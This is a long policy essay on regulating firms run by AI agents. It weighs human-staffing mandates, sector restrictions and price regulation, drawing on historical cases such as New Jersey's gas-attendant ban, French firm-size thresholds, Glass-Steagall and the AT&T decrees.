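New Jersey has required attendants to pump drivers' petrol since 1949, and Oregon adopted the same rule in 1951. Supporters in both states cited safety and jobs, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026). According to The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don't pump their own gas*, supporters in New Jersey also wanted to stop a competitor, Irving Reingold, who had opened a self-service station in Hackensack and undercut other stations. His competitors tried to intimidate him, and when that failed they formed an alliance and proposed the ban. Established insurers or bookkeepers might likewise support a human-staffing requirement to keep out AI-operated newcomers with lower prices.

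The Oregon Office of Economic Analysis, in *Self Service Gas and Taxes* (2012), compared Oregon, which banned self-service gas, with neighbouring Washington, where drivers serve themselves. Oregon's stations employed 9,810 people. At Washington's rate per resident, they would have employed 7,403, so the ban may have supported about 2,400 jobs, though the two states could differ for other reasons. The office also expected that Oregon would have more stations, and therefore more competition, without the ban.

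The evidence on prices is better. In 2018 Oregon began to allow self-service in counties with fewer than 40,000 people, and *Self-service bans and gasoline prices* (Melo, 2024) found that the change lowered prices there by 4.4 cents a gallon. The Cato Institute's *Self-Service Bans and Gasoline Prices*, a brief on the same research, predicts a larger fall in New Jersey and Oregon's cities, where labour costs more. Oregon's drivers buy roughly 1.5 billion gallons a year, so at 4.4 cents a gallon a statewide ban would cost them about $66 million, or $27,000 for each of the 2,400 jobs. This estimate is rough because it applies a rural price effect to the whole state.

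By 1992 drivers in the United States bought almost 80% of their petrol at self-service pumps, but New Jersey and Oregon banned self-service. *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market* (Johnson and Romeo, 2000) found that the bans had slowed the spread of convenience stores that sell petrol in those two states. A likely reason is that one cashier can sell both snacks and petrol only if drivers fill their own tanks. If so, the bans removed an economy of scope. A staffing rule might similarly discourage an AI-operated firm from adding new businesses, if each one needed its own people. But the slower spread of these stores doesn't show that petrol companies were smaller or markets less concentrated.

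Oregon ended its full ban on self-service gasoline in 2023, but stations in its more populous counties must still staff at least half of their pumps with attendants. New Jersey has kept its ban.

### Staff at self-checkout tills

Long Beach, California, has required one employee for every three self-checkout stations since September 2025. Customers may take no more than 15 items through self-checkout, and some locked goods must go through a staffed till. The rule covers drugstores and large food shops, mainly those above 15,000 square feet (Cal Peculiarities, *Clean Up at Self-Service Checkout*, 2025). Supporters argued that self-checkout increases theft and makes shops less safe for workers and customers (City of Long Beach, *Grocery Store and Retail Drug Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up*, 2025).

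Ten of 13 affected shops closed self-checkout entirely and the other three restricted it, according to a city survey of managers and company representatives reported by Donegan (2026) in *Monday Morning Coffee*. Several shops reported more staff around the tills, but the survey did not measure total employment. Customers faced longer queues, and some chains said the rule would influence whether they opened more shops in the city. Companies that dislike a rule have reason to complain about it, and labour groups told the city that the rule had reduced workloads and made shops safer.

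It is unclear how much of this the staffing ratio caused. An employee who watches three machines can probably serve more customers than a cashier at one till, so the ratio alone should not have made self-checkout pointless. The item limit, the ban on locked goods and the public's right to sue over violations may have mattered as much. A supermarket can also go back to cashiers fairly easily, whereas an AI-operated bookkeeping firm could not switch off its agents without closing. It would have to hire people or leave the market.

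Similar rules are spreading. Costa Mesa and Santa Ana adopted nearly identical ordinances in 2026, and Rhode Island will become the first state with such a law in January 2027, according to the employment lawyers Rosenquist and Stilley in *From Long Beach to Providence*. In October a San Francisco supervisor proposed requiring one human cashier for every three kiosks (Hughes 2026, *SF supe proposes ordinance to tie number of self-checkouts*). Better evidence may come from Costa Mesa, whose council plans to review its ordinance's effects in 2027, according to the City of Costa Mesa's *Self-Checkout Ordinance*.

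Rhode Island's penalties may be too low to make grocery stores comply. Stores will need one staffed till for every three self-checkout stations between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. A first violation brings a warning, and later violations bring a daily fine equal to four hours of a clerk's wages, up to $500. If clerks earn $20 an hour, staffing one more till for those 12 hours costs $240, but the fine for leaving it empty is $80. A store that never corrected the problem could also face a claim under the state's deceptive trade practices law, which may be the stronger deterrent. A staffing law for AI-operated firms would need fines that exceed the wages a firm saves and rise with the number of missing employees.

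### Nurses in California's hospitals

A 1999 California law, in force since 2004, limits how many patients a hospital nurse may care for. The limit has been five in ordinary medical and surgical wards since 2005. *The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2012) found that hospitals that had fallen short of the standard reduced the number of patients per nurse, but it did not find that patient safety improved at those hospitals compared with others.

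The hospital staffing ratio is the clearest case of a rule that increased staffing, probably because hospitals could not comply by removing a machine. It was not meant to limit the size of hospitals and, like any constant ratio, gives them little reason to stay small.

### Two people on a train

American rules on train crews are much older. A 1907 Arkansas law required a crew of six on freight trains with 25 or more cars, even those with automatic couplers and air brakes. The law exempted railroads with less than 50 miles of track. Nationally, the average crew fell from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026).

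In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued a rule that generally requires at least two people on each train. The agency began studying the question after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013 and killed 47 people. Most American trains already had two people on board, so the rule mainly prevented future cuts. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the railroads argued that they would have switched to one-person crews without the rule, and that the FRA had ignored the cost of the extra labour.

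The evidence that a second crew member makes trains safer is weak. In 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) said that accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe. By 2024 it was basing its case for a second crew member on research into crews' mental workload, the growing length of trains, a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human error, and first-hand accounts of close calls. One former engineer described a conductor who ran onto the front of the locomotive to warn a child on the track after the horn and bell had failed.

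In August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule, which the Trump administration had defended, by two votes to one. The court held that the FRA did not need statistical proof, partly because major rail accidents are rare and waiting for enough of them would defeat the purpose of a safety rule. An American agency can therefore require staff on fairly weak evidence if Congress has given it broad power over safety. The decision would be little help to an agency that wanted to require staff to keep companies small, because that is not a safety aim.

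The rule is stricter for large railroads. A small railroad can generally start running trains with one person by notifying the FRA and adopting certain safety procedures, unless the trains carry hazardous materials. The largest railroads need the FRA's approval and must show that one person would be at least as safe as two. Unlike a fixed headcount for every company, this approach avoids putting the heaviest burden on the smallest firms. There appears to be no evidence yet on whether the rule has affected the size or number of railroads.

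A minimum crew for each train also rewards longer trains. A railroad needs six people to move 300 cars in three trains, but only two if it joins them into one. Large railroads were already running longer trains before 2024, some nearly three miles long, so the rule did not start the trend. A minimum staff for each company would reward mergers in the same way. If every AI-operated firm had to employ ten people, two firms would need 20 between them, but only ten after they merged.

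### Why so many French firms report 49 employees

When French firms reach 50 employees, they must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, share profits with their staff and report on every employment contract each month. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses these duties to estimate how regulation affects firm size.

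In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, but the French tax data showed too many firms with just under 50 employees and too few at every size above that. Garicano and colleagues calculated from the shortage of larger firms that the duties that begin at 50 employees cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Some firms that would otherwise have had up to about 58 employees stopped at 49. Firms near the threshold also invested more per worker, and their employees worked about 3.6% more hours.

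Large firms ended up about 5% smaller than they would have been without the duties, and small firms about 6% larger. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties reduced national output by 3.4%, mostly because French wages did not fall enough to offset the cost, and unemployment rose. With fully flexible wages, the loss would have been 1.3%. Workers lost the most, and small firms gained.

This is the best evidence that staffing costs can affect firm size, but the effect on large firms was small. It would be smaller still for an AI-operated firm. If wages were 1% of the firm's costs, a 2.3% tax on them would raise its total costs by 0.023%. The extra investment near the threshold suggests that a firm may respond to a rule about employees by buying more machines.

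*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) casts doubt on the estimates. Firms report their own headcount on their tax returns and face no tax penalty for errors. The spike at 49 disappeared when the same firms' employees were counted from payroll records, which employers must file for social security. The share of firms that under-reported their workforce jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, and firms with 51 to leave out two, so that both could report 49.

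Under-reporting their headcount also helped firms avoid their duties. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, rose from about 25% to 60% when the headcount they declared passed 49. Unions looking for firms without a council could usually see only the declared headcount.

Garicano and colleagues had doubted that cheating explained much, because firms near the threshold also changed their investment and hours. Their cost estimates were similar when they used payroll data, since their method depends mainly on the shortage of firms at all sizes above 50 rather than on the spike. But firms are unlikely to have left out exactly enough people to report 49 by accident. Many seem to have avoided the duties by underreporting their staff rather than by staying small, so the true loss is probably below 3.4% of output.

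Firms do seem to have been avoiding the duties themselves. France required profit-sharing only from firms with more than 100 employees, and firms clustered at that number. After the government lowered the threshold to 50 in 1990, the cluster at 100 disappeared, according to *The Effects of Mandatory Profit Sharing on Workers and Firms*. A staffing rule for AI-operated firms should therefore rely on payroll records instead of a headcount the firm declares.

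### Giant companies below the threshold

Like the New York reporting bill, several existing laws would miss a large company with few employees. Suppose an AI-operated firm based in the EU, with operations in France and the United States, has €5 billion in annual turnover and 40 employees. It would escape all of these laws:

| Law | Companies covered | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| US Affordable Care Act | 50 or more full-time employees | Offer health insurance or risk a penalty |
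| French profit-sharing law | 50 or more employees | Share part of any excess profit with employees |
| EU due diligence directive, as amended in 2026 | EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and turnover above €1.5 billion | Look for and address harm to people and the environment in the business and its supply chain |

The first exemption matters little, because a firm with few employees has few people to insure. The penalty would also be small. Garicano and colleagues give a rate of $2,000 for each employee after the first 30, so a firm with 50 employees and no health plan would pay $40,000.

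The EU exemption is more serious because the directive protects people outside the company, such as a supplier's workers. A firm with 40 employees could buy from as many factories as one with 40,000. A company with 5,500 employees could escape the directive by replacing 600 of them with AI agents. For companies from outside the EU, the only threshold is turnover within the EU, so the directive could cover an American firm with 40 employees but not a European one.

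Lowering the threshold would not always be enough. The French law calculates the amount a firm must share as:

½ × excess profit × (wages ÷ value added)

Excess profit here means profit after tax minus 5% of the owners' capital. Suppose two firms each have €900 million of excess profit. In the first, wages are half of value added, so it must share €225 million. The second is AI-operated, with wages of €10 million and value added of €1.5 billion, so it would owe only €3 million even if the law covered it. Under this formula, owners keep more of the profit as AI agents replace employees.

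France's test for which companies need an auditor suits AI-operated firms better. A company generally needs one if it exceeds two of three limits: 50 employees, €10 million in turnover and €5 million in assets. A firm with €5 billion in turnover and more than €5 million in assets would need an auditor even if it employed nobody.

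## Would confining AI firms to particular fields work?

A sector restriction would limit how far an AI-operated firm could spread across the economy, which neither antitrust law nor a staffing rule does well. But the firm could still monopolise the fields it was allowed in, and the restriction could protect that monopoly by preventing AI firms in neighbouring industries from entering. The United States has put such limits on railways, banks and the telephone company AT&T. They lasted for decades, though companies found ways around them and regulators struggled to define the boundaries between fields.

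### What the rule limits

In Crane's example, an AI-driven insurer goes on to prevent fires, build homes and make cars. Each business would teach it things it could use in the next. An insurer that has handled a million claims knows which wiring causes fires, and a company that can prevent fires can design a safer house. If the law confined the firm to insurance, it could use this knowledge to set premiums but not to build houses, though it could still grow until it insured every house in the country.

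A firm confined to one field could grow only as large as that field. In an economy of 1,000 equal fields, a firm that monopolised one would make 0.1% of all sales. Real fields vary widely in size. Health care makes up about 18% of the American economy, so a firm that took over all of it would be bigger than a conglomerate with a tenth of every market. A legislature that wanted to limit firms' total size would have to divide health care into several fields.

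A sector restriction can also raise prices. Suppose an AI-operated payroll firm could add bookkeeping for $2 million a year plus $100 of computing per client. With 10,000 bookkeeping clients, its cost would be $300 per client, so the dominant bookkeeper could not charge much more than $300 without drawing the payroll firm into the market. If the law keeps the payroll firm out, the nearest rival is again a newcomer with costs of $1,100 per client, and the bookkeeper can charge $1,000.

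### Four ways to write the rule

| Design | What an AI-operated insurer could not do | How it could still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for named fields | Anything its licence does not list | Monopolise insurance |
| Ban on named fields | Enter housebuilding, for example | Enter any field not on the list, including new ones |
| Ban on competing with its customers | Sell agents to housebuilders and also build houses | Enter fields where it supplies nobody |
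| Limit on the model's abilities | Use a model that can design houses | Run a separate model for each field |

A licence that limits a firm to named fields is the strictest design, and the EU already applies a version of it to insurers. They may conduct only insurance and "operations arising directly therefrom", mainly so that losses in other businesses do not endanger policyholders. Crane's insurer therefore could not build homes in the EU. But the rule applies only to the insurance company itself, so a parent company may own both an insurer and a housebuilder.

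Limiting a model's abilities could make it worse at its permitted job. People who excel at one task are often less outstanding at others, which is a reason for them to specialise. Crane cites a 2019 study in which an AI's performance did not decline as it learned to play more video games. If the best bookkeeping model is also good at law and engineering, a rule that allowed only narrow models would give clients worse bookkeeping.

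### Where does one field end?

The North American industry classification divides the economy into 20 sectors and about 1,000 industries. Bookkeeping and payroll are different industries in the same sector. A licence limited to one industry would prevent an AI bookkeeping firm from adding payroll, so the firm would lose the saving from running both on one system. If the licence covered the whole sector, the firm could also practise law, design buildings and treat animals, because the classification puts all of these under professional services.

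General-purpose AI makes the choice harder. Crane expects scores or hundreds of unrelated tasks to become related as AI finds patterns they share. A regulator that grouped fields by the skills they require would have to keep merging them, until the restriction had little effect.

Defining a field by what customers pay for would be easier, since invoices and tax records show what a firm sells. An insurer could then study wiring but not sell it. However, it could offer free fire alarms with its policies, then free rewiring with its more expensive ones. The regulator would have to decide when a free extra had become a separate business.

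### Licensing agents instead of companies

Hadfield and Koh suggest licensing agents to keep unpredictable ones from doing harm. An agent might also have to work on an approved platform where others could monitor it. The licences would not limit how many fields a company enters.

Licensing people slows a firm's growth a little, because a law firm that wants a thousand lawyers has to find a thousand qualified people. But one licence might cover every copy of an AI agent. The licence would then be a fixed cost that favours larger firms, like the salary of a required director. An AI developer could remove that advantage by getting the agent licensed once and renting it to large and small firms, which would spread the cost over all their clients.

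Agent licences could still help to enforce a restriction on companies. If agents had to use approved platforms, the platforms' records would show which fields each company's agents worked in. A regulator could then spot an insurer that had started designing houses.

### Work that already requires a licensed person

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025, keeps AI out of most of therapy. No person or company may offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and records, but they may not let it counsel clients, detect emotions, make therapeutic decisions, or write treatment plans without their review. The state's licensing department (IDFPR, 2025) can investigate suspected violations, and each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

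The Illinois therapy law works as a strong human-staffing requirement, because the number of therapists has to grow with the number of clients. If each therapist sees 25 clients a week, a company with 100,000 weekly clients needs 4,000 therapists. But the law doesn't limit a company's share of the market, so one company could employ every therapist in Illinois. It also exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, which gives chatbot makers a reason to change how they describe their products.

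Seven states now ban AI therapy chatbots (Ruder 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). Other laws restrict what an AI may call itself. A common aim of state companion-bot laws is to stop chatbots from misrepresenting themselves as licensed professionals (Tobey, Carr and Atleson 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Oregon bars any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title (Quarles, *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*). A company could obey a rule about titles and still have AI do much of the work.

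Medical licensing laws are generally written for human licence holders, but Utah has made an exception. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about a tenth of later ones, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A licence for one routine task can open up most of a field, since renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

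In 2025 England's solicitors' regulator, the SRA, authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm there to provide legal services purely through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts in the small claims court. Its system is not allowed to suggest case law, an area where language models often invent sources, and it takes each step only after the client approves it. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces.

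In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which handles immigration. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) reports that LawFairy has since obtained a UK visa for a Swiss client. A lawyer quoted in *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) says that the SRA permits such services only in "narrow, standardised areas of law". But the number of areas can grow, and Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reported that Garfield was already considering taking on claims over housing repairs.

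The SRA's approach would slow a firm's spread only while its AI was unreliable. The regulator is concerned with whether clients will get competent service, so a firm that handles debt work well has a good argument for being allowed to take on housing work. A restriction meant to limit size would have to refuse some firms because they were already large, however good their work was.

Rules on ownership come closer to doing this. Thomas notes that India bars non-lawyers from owning law firms, and most American states have a similar rule. An AI conglomerate could not buy such a firm even if AI were allowed to do all its work. Many states also bar ordinary companies from owning medical practices, but investors get around this by having a doctor own the practice on paper while their management company supplies the offices, staff and software and takes much of the profit in fees. An AI-operated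 firm could do the same.

### Railways that owned coal mines

Around 1900, a few railways carried most of Pennsylvania's anthracite, a hard coal used to heat homes. They also controlled most of the mines, so independent mines had to ship their coal on a competitor's trains. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying goods they produced or had an interest in, except timber and supplies for their own use. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) explains that the rule was meant to make railways serve all shippers equally instead of favouring their own businesses.

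The Supreme Court soon weakened the rule. In 1909 it held that a railway could carry coal from a company in which it only owned shares, and coal that it had mined itself but sold before shipping it. The Delaware, Lackawanna and Western Railroad then helped create a coal company with almost the same shareholders and sold it the coal at the mine. The Court rejected that arrangement in 1915 because the coal company was not truly independent. But in 1936 it allowed a railway owned by U.S. Steel to carry the group's steel, because the parent company owned the steelworks and the railway did not.

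An AI conglomerate could use the same structure, with one parent company owning a separate subsidiary for each field. Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, wants courts hearing lawsuits over harm done by AI to trace the chain of ownership upward until they find human investors and managers. A sector restriction would need a similar rule to have much effect beyond increasing the number of subsidiaries.

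No one seems to have measured well how the railway rule affected coal prices. The government separated several railways from their mines, but relied heavily on the Sherman Act to do so. Oil and gas later replaced most anthracite in homes. Congress dropped the rule in 1995, when it abolished the agency that regulated railways.

### Banks, securities and shops

The Banking Act of 1933, usually called Glass-Steagall, barred banks that took deposits from underwriting most corporate securities. An underwriter buys new shares or bonds from a company and sells them to investors. J.P. Morgan chose to keep taking deposits, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 barred companies that owned two or more banks from owning most other kinds of business.

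Companies with only one bank were exempt, and many large banks reorganised to use the exemption before Congress ended it in 1970. The law then defined a bank as an institution that both took deposits payable on demand and made commercial loans. Retailers and industrial companies bought banks and dropped one of the two activities so that the definition no longer applied. Congress stopped new purchases of that kind in 1987.

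The securities ban had a different weakness. It prohibited banks from affiliating with firms "engaged principally" in underwriting, but in 1987 the Federal Reserve decided that an affiliate could earn up to 5% of its revenue from the forbidden business, and it raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996. Because the limit was a share of revenue, a bank could do more corporate underwriting by moving its legal trade in government bonds into the same affiliate. A rule that let an AI-operated firm earn a small share of its revenue outside its field would have the same weakness, and would allow the largest firms to do the most outside business.

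Research on the securities ban is mostly unfavourable to it. The ban was meant partly to stop banks from selling bad securities to their own customers. But the economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan compared securities issued in the 1920s and found that those underwritten by banks' affiliates had defaulted less often than similar ones from investment banks. Amar Gande, Manju Puri and Anthony Saunders found that when banks returned to the business decades later, underwriting fees fell and the market became less concentrated. This fits the example of the payroll firm, since the ban had protected investment banks from some of their strongest potential rivals.

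In 1998 the bank Citicorp merged with the insurance and securities group Travelers under a temporary exemption, and Congress repealed the ban on such combinations the following year. The separation of banks from ordinary commerce has mostly survived. Walmart applied to open a bank in 2005 and withdrew two years later after strong opposition, though an exemption still allows some industrial companies to own banks. Sector restrictions may last longer when the companies on both sides want to keep them.

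### AT&T and computers

In 1949 the US government sued AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the country's telephones. Bell's local companies bought equipment only from Bell's own manufacturer, Western Electric, and Bell refused to license patents to competitors. The government wanted to break up the company but settled in 1956 for a decree that barred Bell from entering any industry except telecommunications and made it license all its existing patents for free.

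The patents covered far more than telephones, since Bell's laboratories had invented the transistor and the solar cell. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*, studied the 7,820 patents, 1.3% of all patents in force in the United States. About 58% had their main use outside telecommunications. The decree increased other companies' citations of Bell's patents by 17% over the next five years, which suggests that more inventors were building on Bell's work. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase.

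Almost all of the increase came in fields unrelated to telecommunications. Bell still refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made, so rivals in its own industry gained little from free access to the technology. The decree helped other industries grow but left Bell's monopoly in place. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with allowing independent American chipmakers "to really get started".

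Watzinger and colleagues attribute the extra innovation to the free patents, and their study cannot show what the sector restriction would have achieved alone. The two remedies probably worked better together, because a young chipmaker could use Bell's patents without fearing that Bell would start selling chips to its customers. A court that ordered an AI-operated insurer out of housebuilding could similarly make it license its building agents to the remaining housebuilders. Housebuilding might then fall much less than if the agents stopped work.

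The limits on AT&T's business became harder to enforce as telephones and computers grew more alike. In the 1970s AT&T offered a terminal that could store and edit data. IBM objected that this was data processing, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that the terminal was communications equipment. AT&T's researchers had also created the Unix operating system, which the company could not freely sell as a computer product. AT&T licensed it cheaply to universities, which improved it and spread it widely.

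AT&T became free to enter computing in 1984, when it gave up its local telephone companies to settle another government lawsuit. It bought the computer maker NCR in 1991, lost heavily and spun it off five years later. AT&T's technical ability did not guarantee success in a related industry. The restriction may still have done harm, since AT&T might have done better if it had entered computing in the 1950s.

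### The limits on AT&T's offspring

The local companies became seven regional firms, and the 1984 settlement put limits on them instead. They could not offer long-distance calls, make telephone equipment or provide information services. The regional firms still controlled the local lines that long-distance companies needed to reach customers, so the government feared that they would treat rivals as Bell had. The firms kept asking for exceptions, and Harold Greene, the judge who supervised the settlement, spent years deciding what they could do.

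As competition in long-distance calls grew, AT&T's share of revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about 55% ten years later. The limits on the regional companies helped, because none of them had a long-distance business to favour. But the regional companies also had to give AT&T's rivals connections as good as AT&T's, so the fall in AT&T's share does not show how much the sector restriction achieved by itself.

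The limits also had costs. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated that regulatory delays to voicemail, partly caused by the ban on information services, had cost consumers around $1 billion a year. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let the regional companies offer long-distance calls to their own customers once they had opened their local networks to competitors. Hausman and two colleagues later estimated that their entry into the long-distance market cut customers' long-distance bills by about a tenth in New York and Texas, two of the first states where it happened.

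By the end of 2003, all the regional companies had permission to enter the long-distance market. Within a little over two years, two of them had bought AT&T and MCI, the largest long-distance companies. The restriction had kept the industries apart for about two decades, but they did not stay separate after it was lifted.

### Separating AI developers from their customers

An AI developer that sells agents to insurers and also runs an insurer could favour its own insurer over its customers, much as a railway that owned a coal mine could favour its own coal over that of rival mines. Narechania and Sitaraman propose separating cloud computing, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate, from the AI models and applications that run on it. Cloud companies would then sell computing to everyone and have no models of their own to favour.

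That boundary would miss many AI-operated firms. A developer that rented all its computing could still sell agents to insurers while running its own insurance company. For AI models, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest equal-access rules. These would let a developer compete with its customers if it treated them as well as it treated its own businesses. A full separation would have to bar the developer from owning businesses that compete with its customers.

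Requiring an AI developer to charge all its customers the same price might not be enough to protect them. Suppose an agent costs a developer $20 per insurance policy, and the developer charges every insurer $80, including its own division. Other costs come to $25, and a policy sells for $100. Independent insurers lose $5 on each policy. The developer's division also loses $5 on paper, but the $80 it pays stays within the company, which makes $55 per policy overall. A regulator would have to work out the agent's true cost to see the problem, but it could enforce a ban on developers owning insurers just by finding out who owns them. This ease of enforcement is one of Narechania and Sitaraman's main arguments for separation.

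The efficiency objection is that separation gives up savings. A developer could not use its agents' skills to run businesses in its customers' industries. Separation could also add a second monopoly markup, as with the motor and the pump. The developer might also learn less if it no longer saw how its agents performed in a real insurance company.

The markup argument is weak if the developer's customers compete with each other. If several pump makers bought the same $60 motor and had no other costs, competition would lower the price of a pump to $60, the same as the merged company would charge. An insurer could also agree to share its agents' records with the developer. Narechania and Sitaraman add that separation could encourage innovation, because cloud companies would have to improve their own service and their customers could build products without being pushed towards the cloud companies'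 own products.

The loss of economies of scope is a harder objection to answer. If one system could run both insurance and housebuilding for little more than it costs to run either, separate companies would duplicate much of the spending. Independent firms in both industries could recover part of the saving by renting the same agents, as long as the developer charged a reasonable price. But a developer with no insurance business could still overcharge every insurer or refuse to supply some of them, which is why Narechania and Sitaraman would combine separation with equal-access rules.

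## Should a dominant AI firm be left whole and regulated instead?

Leaving a dominant AI-operated firm whole can avoid a great deal of duplicated cost, but customers benefit only if a rival or a regulator stops the firm from keeping the savings. Governments have long controlled monopolists' prices, with mixed results, and price control does little to limit the political power of a giant firm's owners. Proposals to regulate the goals of the firm's AI are still only sketches. However, if the firm is broken up, the competing firms may replace workers faster than a monopolist would.

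### What one firm saves

Ten bookkeeping firms need ten $10 million systems, but a single firm needs only one, which saves $90 million a year, or $900 per client. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom Crane cites, similarly argued that if two telephone networks competed, a customer might need two telephones, two lines and two bills.

A single firm can also avoid successive markups, as in the earlier example of the motor and the pump. The table compares four ways of organising that business. The buyers' gain is the most they would have paid for their pumps minus what they actually pay.

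| Arrangement | Pumps sold | Profit | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate monopolies | 20 | $1,200 | $200 | $1,400 |
| Merged monopoly with one price | 40 | $1,600 | $800 | $2,400 |
| Merged monopoly that charges each buyer their maximum | 80 | $3,200 | $0 | $3,200 |
| Several rivals with the same costs | 80 | $0 | $3,200 | $3,200 |

In the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai explains that a monopolist who knew the most each buyer would pay could charge a penny less and make every worthwhile sale. Buyers normally hide this information, so some of those sales are lost. Copies of one AI have no reason to hide it from each other, so Dai expects merged monopolies to charge each other efficient prices. If a single AI ran the whole economy, all such inefficiencies would disappear.

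But that argument covers only sales inside the company. Households would still be outside it and would still have reason to hide how much they would pay. If the AI could predict this anyway, as Crane thinks likely, the company could make every worthwhile sale and keep the whole gain, which would be perfectly efficient but leave customers no better off.

Hadfield and Koh note that a large firm need not have market power. If a rival could quickly replace the firm, it needs little regulation. Leaving a firm whole is much harder to justify when nobody else can offer the service at a similar cost.

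Relying on one firm also carries a risk that the cost figures leave out. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same agent may all make the same mistake, so their errors don't average out. Their example is the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading probably worsened a fall that cut share values by about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Ten firms that rented the same model would share much of this weakness, so splitting up the dominant firm would reduce the risk only if the new firms used different systems.

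### The case for dispersed power

In the Alcoa case, Judge Learned Hand wrote that one purpose of the antitrust laws was to preserve an economy of small competing units "for its own sake and in spite of possible cost". The Supreme Court endorsed this passage in two merger cases in the 1960s. Crane doubts that voters would still accept that cost in an economy run by AI.

The cost of dividing a dominant firm's business depends on how many firms share it. Two bookkeeping firms would cost $100 more per client than one, while ten would cost $900 more. A country could therefore have an alternative to the dominant firm fairly cheaply, even if it could not afford an industry of small businesses.

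Hadshar (2025) makes a modern version of the political argument in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. Hadshar fears that AI could displace workers and leave most people with much less economic and political power. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the article, Hadshar notes that some people mainly fear a deliberate seizure of power, while others fear economic forces that empower a few people who never sought it. Limits on firm size address the second fear more directly, since a chief executive or head of state could seize power without first dominating any market.

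*Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* explains that the loss of jobs matters politically because rulers and employers have to listen to people whose work they need. If AI agents do the work, capital can replace labour, and the ownership of capital is far more concentrated. Breaking up a dominant firm would divide power among more owners, but workers who own no capital would have no more leverage under ten thousand small AI-operated firms that employed nobody than under one giant firm.

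The economist Robin Hanson thinks people are too quick to expect giant firms. Marx and Engels predicted that a monopolist would take over each industry and that the monopolists would merge into a few firms that ran everything. Most scholars now think even unregulated firms would not grow that large. A company gains by making something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or if a contract with a supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson complains that people who worry about AI often treat this history as irrelevant.

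Crane acknowledges a similar record of failed predictions in antitrust. Around 1900, many economists thought that heavy fixed costs made monopoly or collusion inevitable in much of manufacturing. Courts rejected that argument, and later economists abandoned many of its assumptions. These failed predictions are a good reason to wait for evidence before breaking up firms, but a weaker reason to expect AI-operated firms to stay small, because the difficulty of coordinating people helped limit the earlier giants.

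A dominant AI firm might not last even if regulators leave it whole. Crane cites the physicist Geoffrey West's finding that half of publicly traded companies go bankrupt or get bought within about ten years. Crane suspects that AI-driven firms could escape this pattern by continually finding new uses for their technology. Klein and Wieczorek expect the opposite in fast-changing fields, where general AI models improve faster than any one firm can adapt them, so the firm's own AI tools quickly lose value. But if a monopolist overcharged its clients by $80 million a year, waiting ten years for it to fail would cost them $800 million.

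### Regulating prices and access

Governments have traditionally let electricity, water and telephone monopolies charge enough to cover their costs plus a reasonable profit. Suppose a regulator lets the bookkeeper earn 10% on its $20 million of costs. The price is then $220 per client instead of $1,000, and the profit is $2 million. If the firm later halves its computing cost, its total cost drops to $15 million and its price to $165, but its profit also falls, to $1.5 million.

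Regulators usually let a company earn a return on its capital rather than on all its costs. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that this gives the company a reason to own too much equipment. An AI-operated firm might buy chips it could have rented for less.

A price cap rewards efficiency better. If the regulator fixes the price at $220 for five years, halving the computing cost raises the firm's profit from $2 million to $7 million. Britain capped British Telecom's main prices in a similar way after privatising it in 1984. But a cap also rewards a firm for letting its service get worse, and it may suit AI badly because costs can change quickly. If the bookkeeper's total cost per client halved every year, after four years it would be charging $220 for a service that cost $12.50 to provide.

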